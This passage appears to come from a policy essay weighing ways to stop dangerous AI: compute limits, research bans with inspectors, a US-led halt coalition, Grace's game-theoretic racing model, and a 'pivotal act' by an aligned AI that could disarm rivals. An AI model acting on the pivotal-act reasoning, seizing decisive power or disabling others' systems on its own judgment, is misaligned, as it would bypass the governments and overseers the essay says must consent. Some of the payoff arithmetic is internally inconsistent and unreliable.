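Limiting chips would not be enough, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A training run that needs 16 chips today would need about five next year and less than one after three years. The coalition would therefore also ban some AI research. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

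They admit that governments do not yet have the political will, that a state could run a secret project, and that a new approach to AI might need few chips. The halt might last for decades. So it needs very adequate institutions, though for a different task from hardening. Inspectors would have to get into military data centres in countries that distrust each other, whereas hardening involves tasks like persuading hospitals to update their computers.

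A state-led coalition could start with a few allies, who could agree faster than the whole world. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, reports a proposal by Rob Bensinger, who opposes an American race to superintelligence and wants the United States to lead an international alliance to halt it instead. But Scher and colleagues think even the United States and China together would gain only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere, and a coalition without China would presumably gain less. The coalition would also have to stop its own companies first, or outsiders would see it as a way of protecting the American lead.

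The third possibility is regulation after alignment is solved. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that, without a pivotal act, governments would still have to keep unsafe actors away from advanced AI. Its writer thinks good enough regulation is more likely than an aligned AI arriving in time and successfully carrying out a pivotal act.

A commenter objected that a regime able to guarantee this forever would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that its rulers might use the same powers against dissidents. The writer replied that regulation would stop some companies and researchers from doing what they liked, as many laws do, and would leave democracy intact. Who is right probably depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires, because a society can stay free while inspecting a few hundred data centres, but not while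 inspecting everyone's laptop.

Another commenter doubted that a ban would be necessary, because an aligned AI could build so much industry, perhaps in space, that no later system could catch up, and could use that industry to block germs and secure software. This would spare institutions most of the work of adopting defences, but they would still have to tolerate one developer becoming stronger than any country. The post's author expected a frightened public to demand limits on that developer's power. The commenter conceded that rapid expansion could let one power disarm its rivals, and that every option would look frightening without a deal between them.

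### Is it easier to stop a few projects?

Institutions that harden the world slowly might still be good at stopping new technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that people routinely give up or delay valuable technology because of safety or ethics. Its examples include human cloning, nuclear energy and strep A vaccines. American regulators kept those vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. A pessimist would count that delay as a failure of adequacy, but the same caution would be useful if the task were to keep dangerous AI from being built.

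Grace also complains of a double standard, in which some people in AI safety dismissed worldwide coordination as hopelessly ambitious while working on an AI that could take over the world safely. Judged on the same six dimensions, the takeover plan seems at least as demanding as coordination.

She questions the assumption that rivals must race. In one of her models, two sides can each pay 1 to build powerful AI. If either builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster, a side that built alone takes 10 from the other. When the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a side that builds alone loses 1 on average, and both sides do best if neither builds. But a side that expects the other to build prefers to build too, because it then loses 6 on average instead of 10.

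With the same payoffs, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does if the risk is below 45 per cent, and neither wants to build if it is above 90 per cent. Between those figures, the two sides are like the hospitals with their messaging system, and a halt can hold as long as each expects the other to keep it. Progress on alignment could make a halt harder to maintain. If latecomers believed that the leader's methods had cut the risk to 20 per cent, they would want to race again.

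In some ways, a halt is easier than hardening. A few dozen companies and a specialised chip industry are much easier to find than millions of neglected servers. In 2026 the US government restricted a frontier developer at short notice under existing export powers. But most of these companies would resist a halt, whereas the owner of a neglected server usually just has other priorities.

A halt also has to be nearly perfect, because one secret AI project could defeat it. If ten projects each have a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking it undetected, the chance of getting through ten years without a breach is 37 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each project's yearly risk has to be about 0.1 per cent. Governments could probably begin a halt faster than they could harden everything, but a halt would be harder to maintain.

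An aligned AI could help inspectors keep it up, provided its developer offered the AI to several countries and each had its own way of testing it. Critch himself thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers are not the ones planning to use them. A legislature could give that job to a public body with a written mandate and judges who can overrule it.

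The case for a pivotal act would be much stronger if a developer had shown governments convincing evidence of an imminent danger, offered them its AI for inspections, and seen them refuse. No developer has yet done this. Even after a refusal, a developer would have to show that it could carry out the act without starting a war, and that its leaders were fit to hold the power afterwards.
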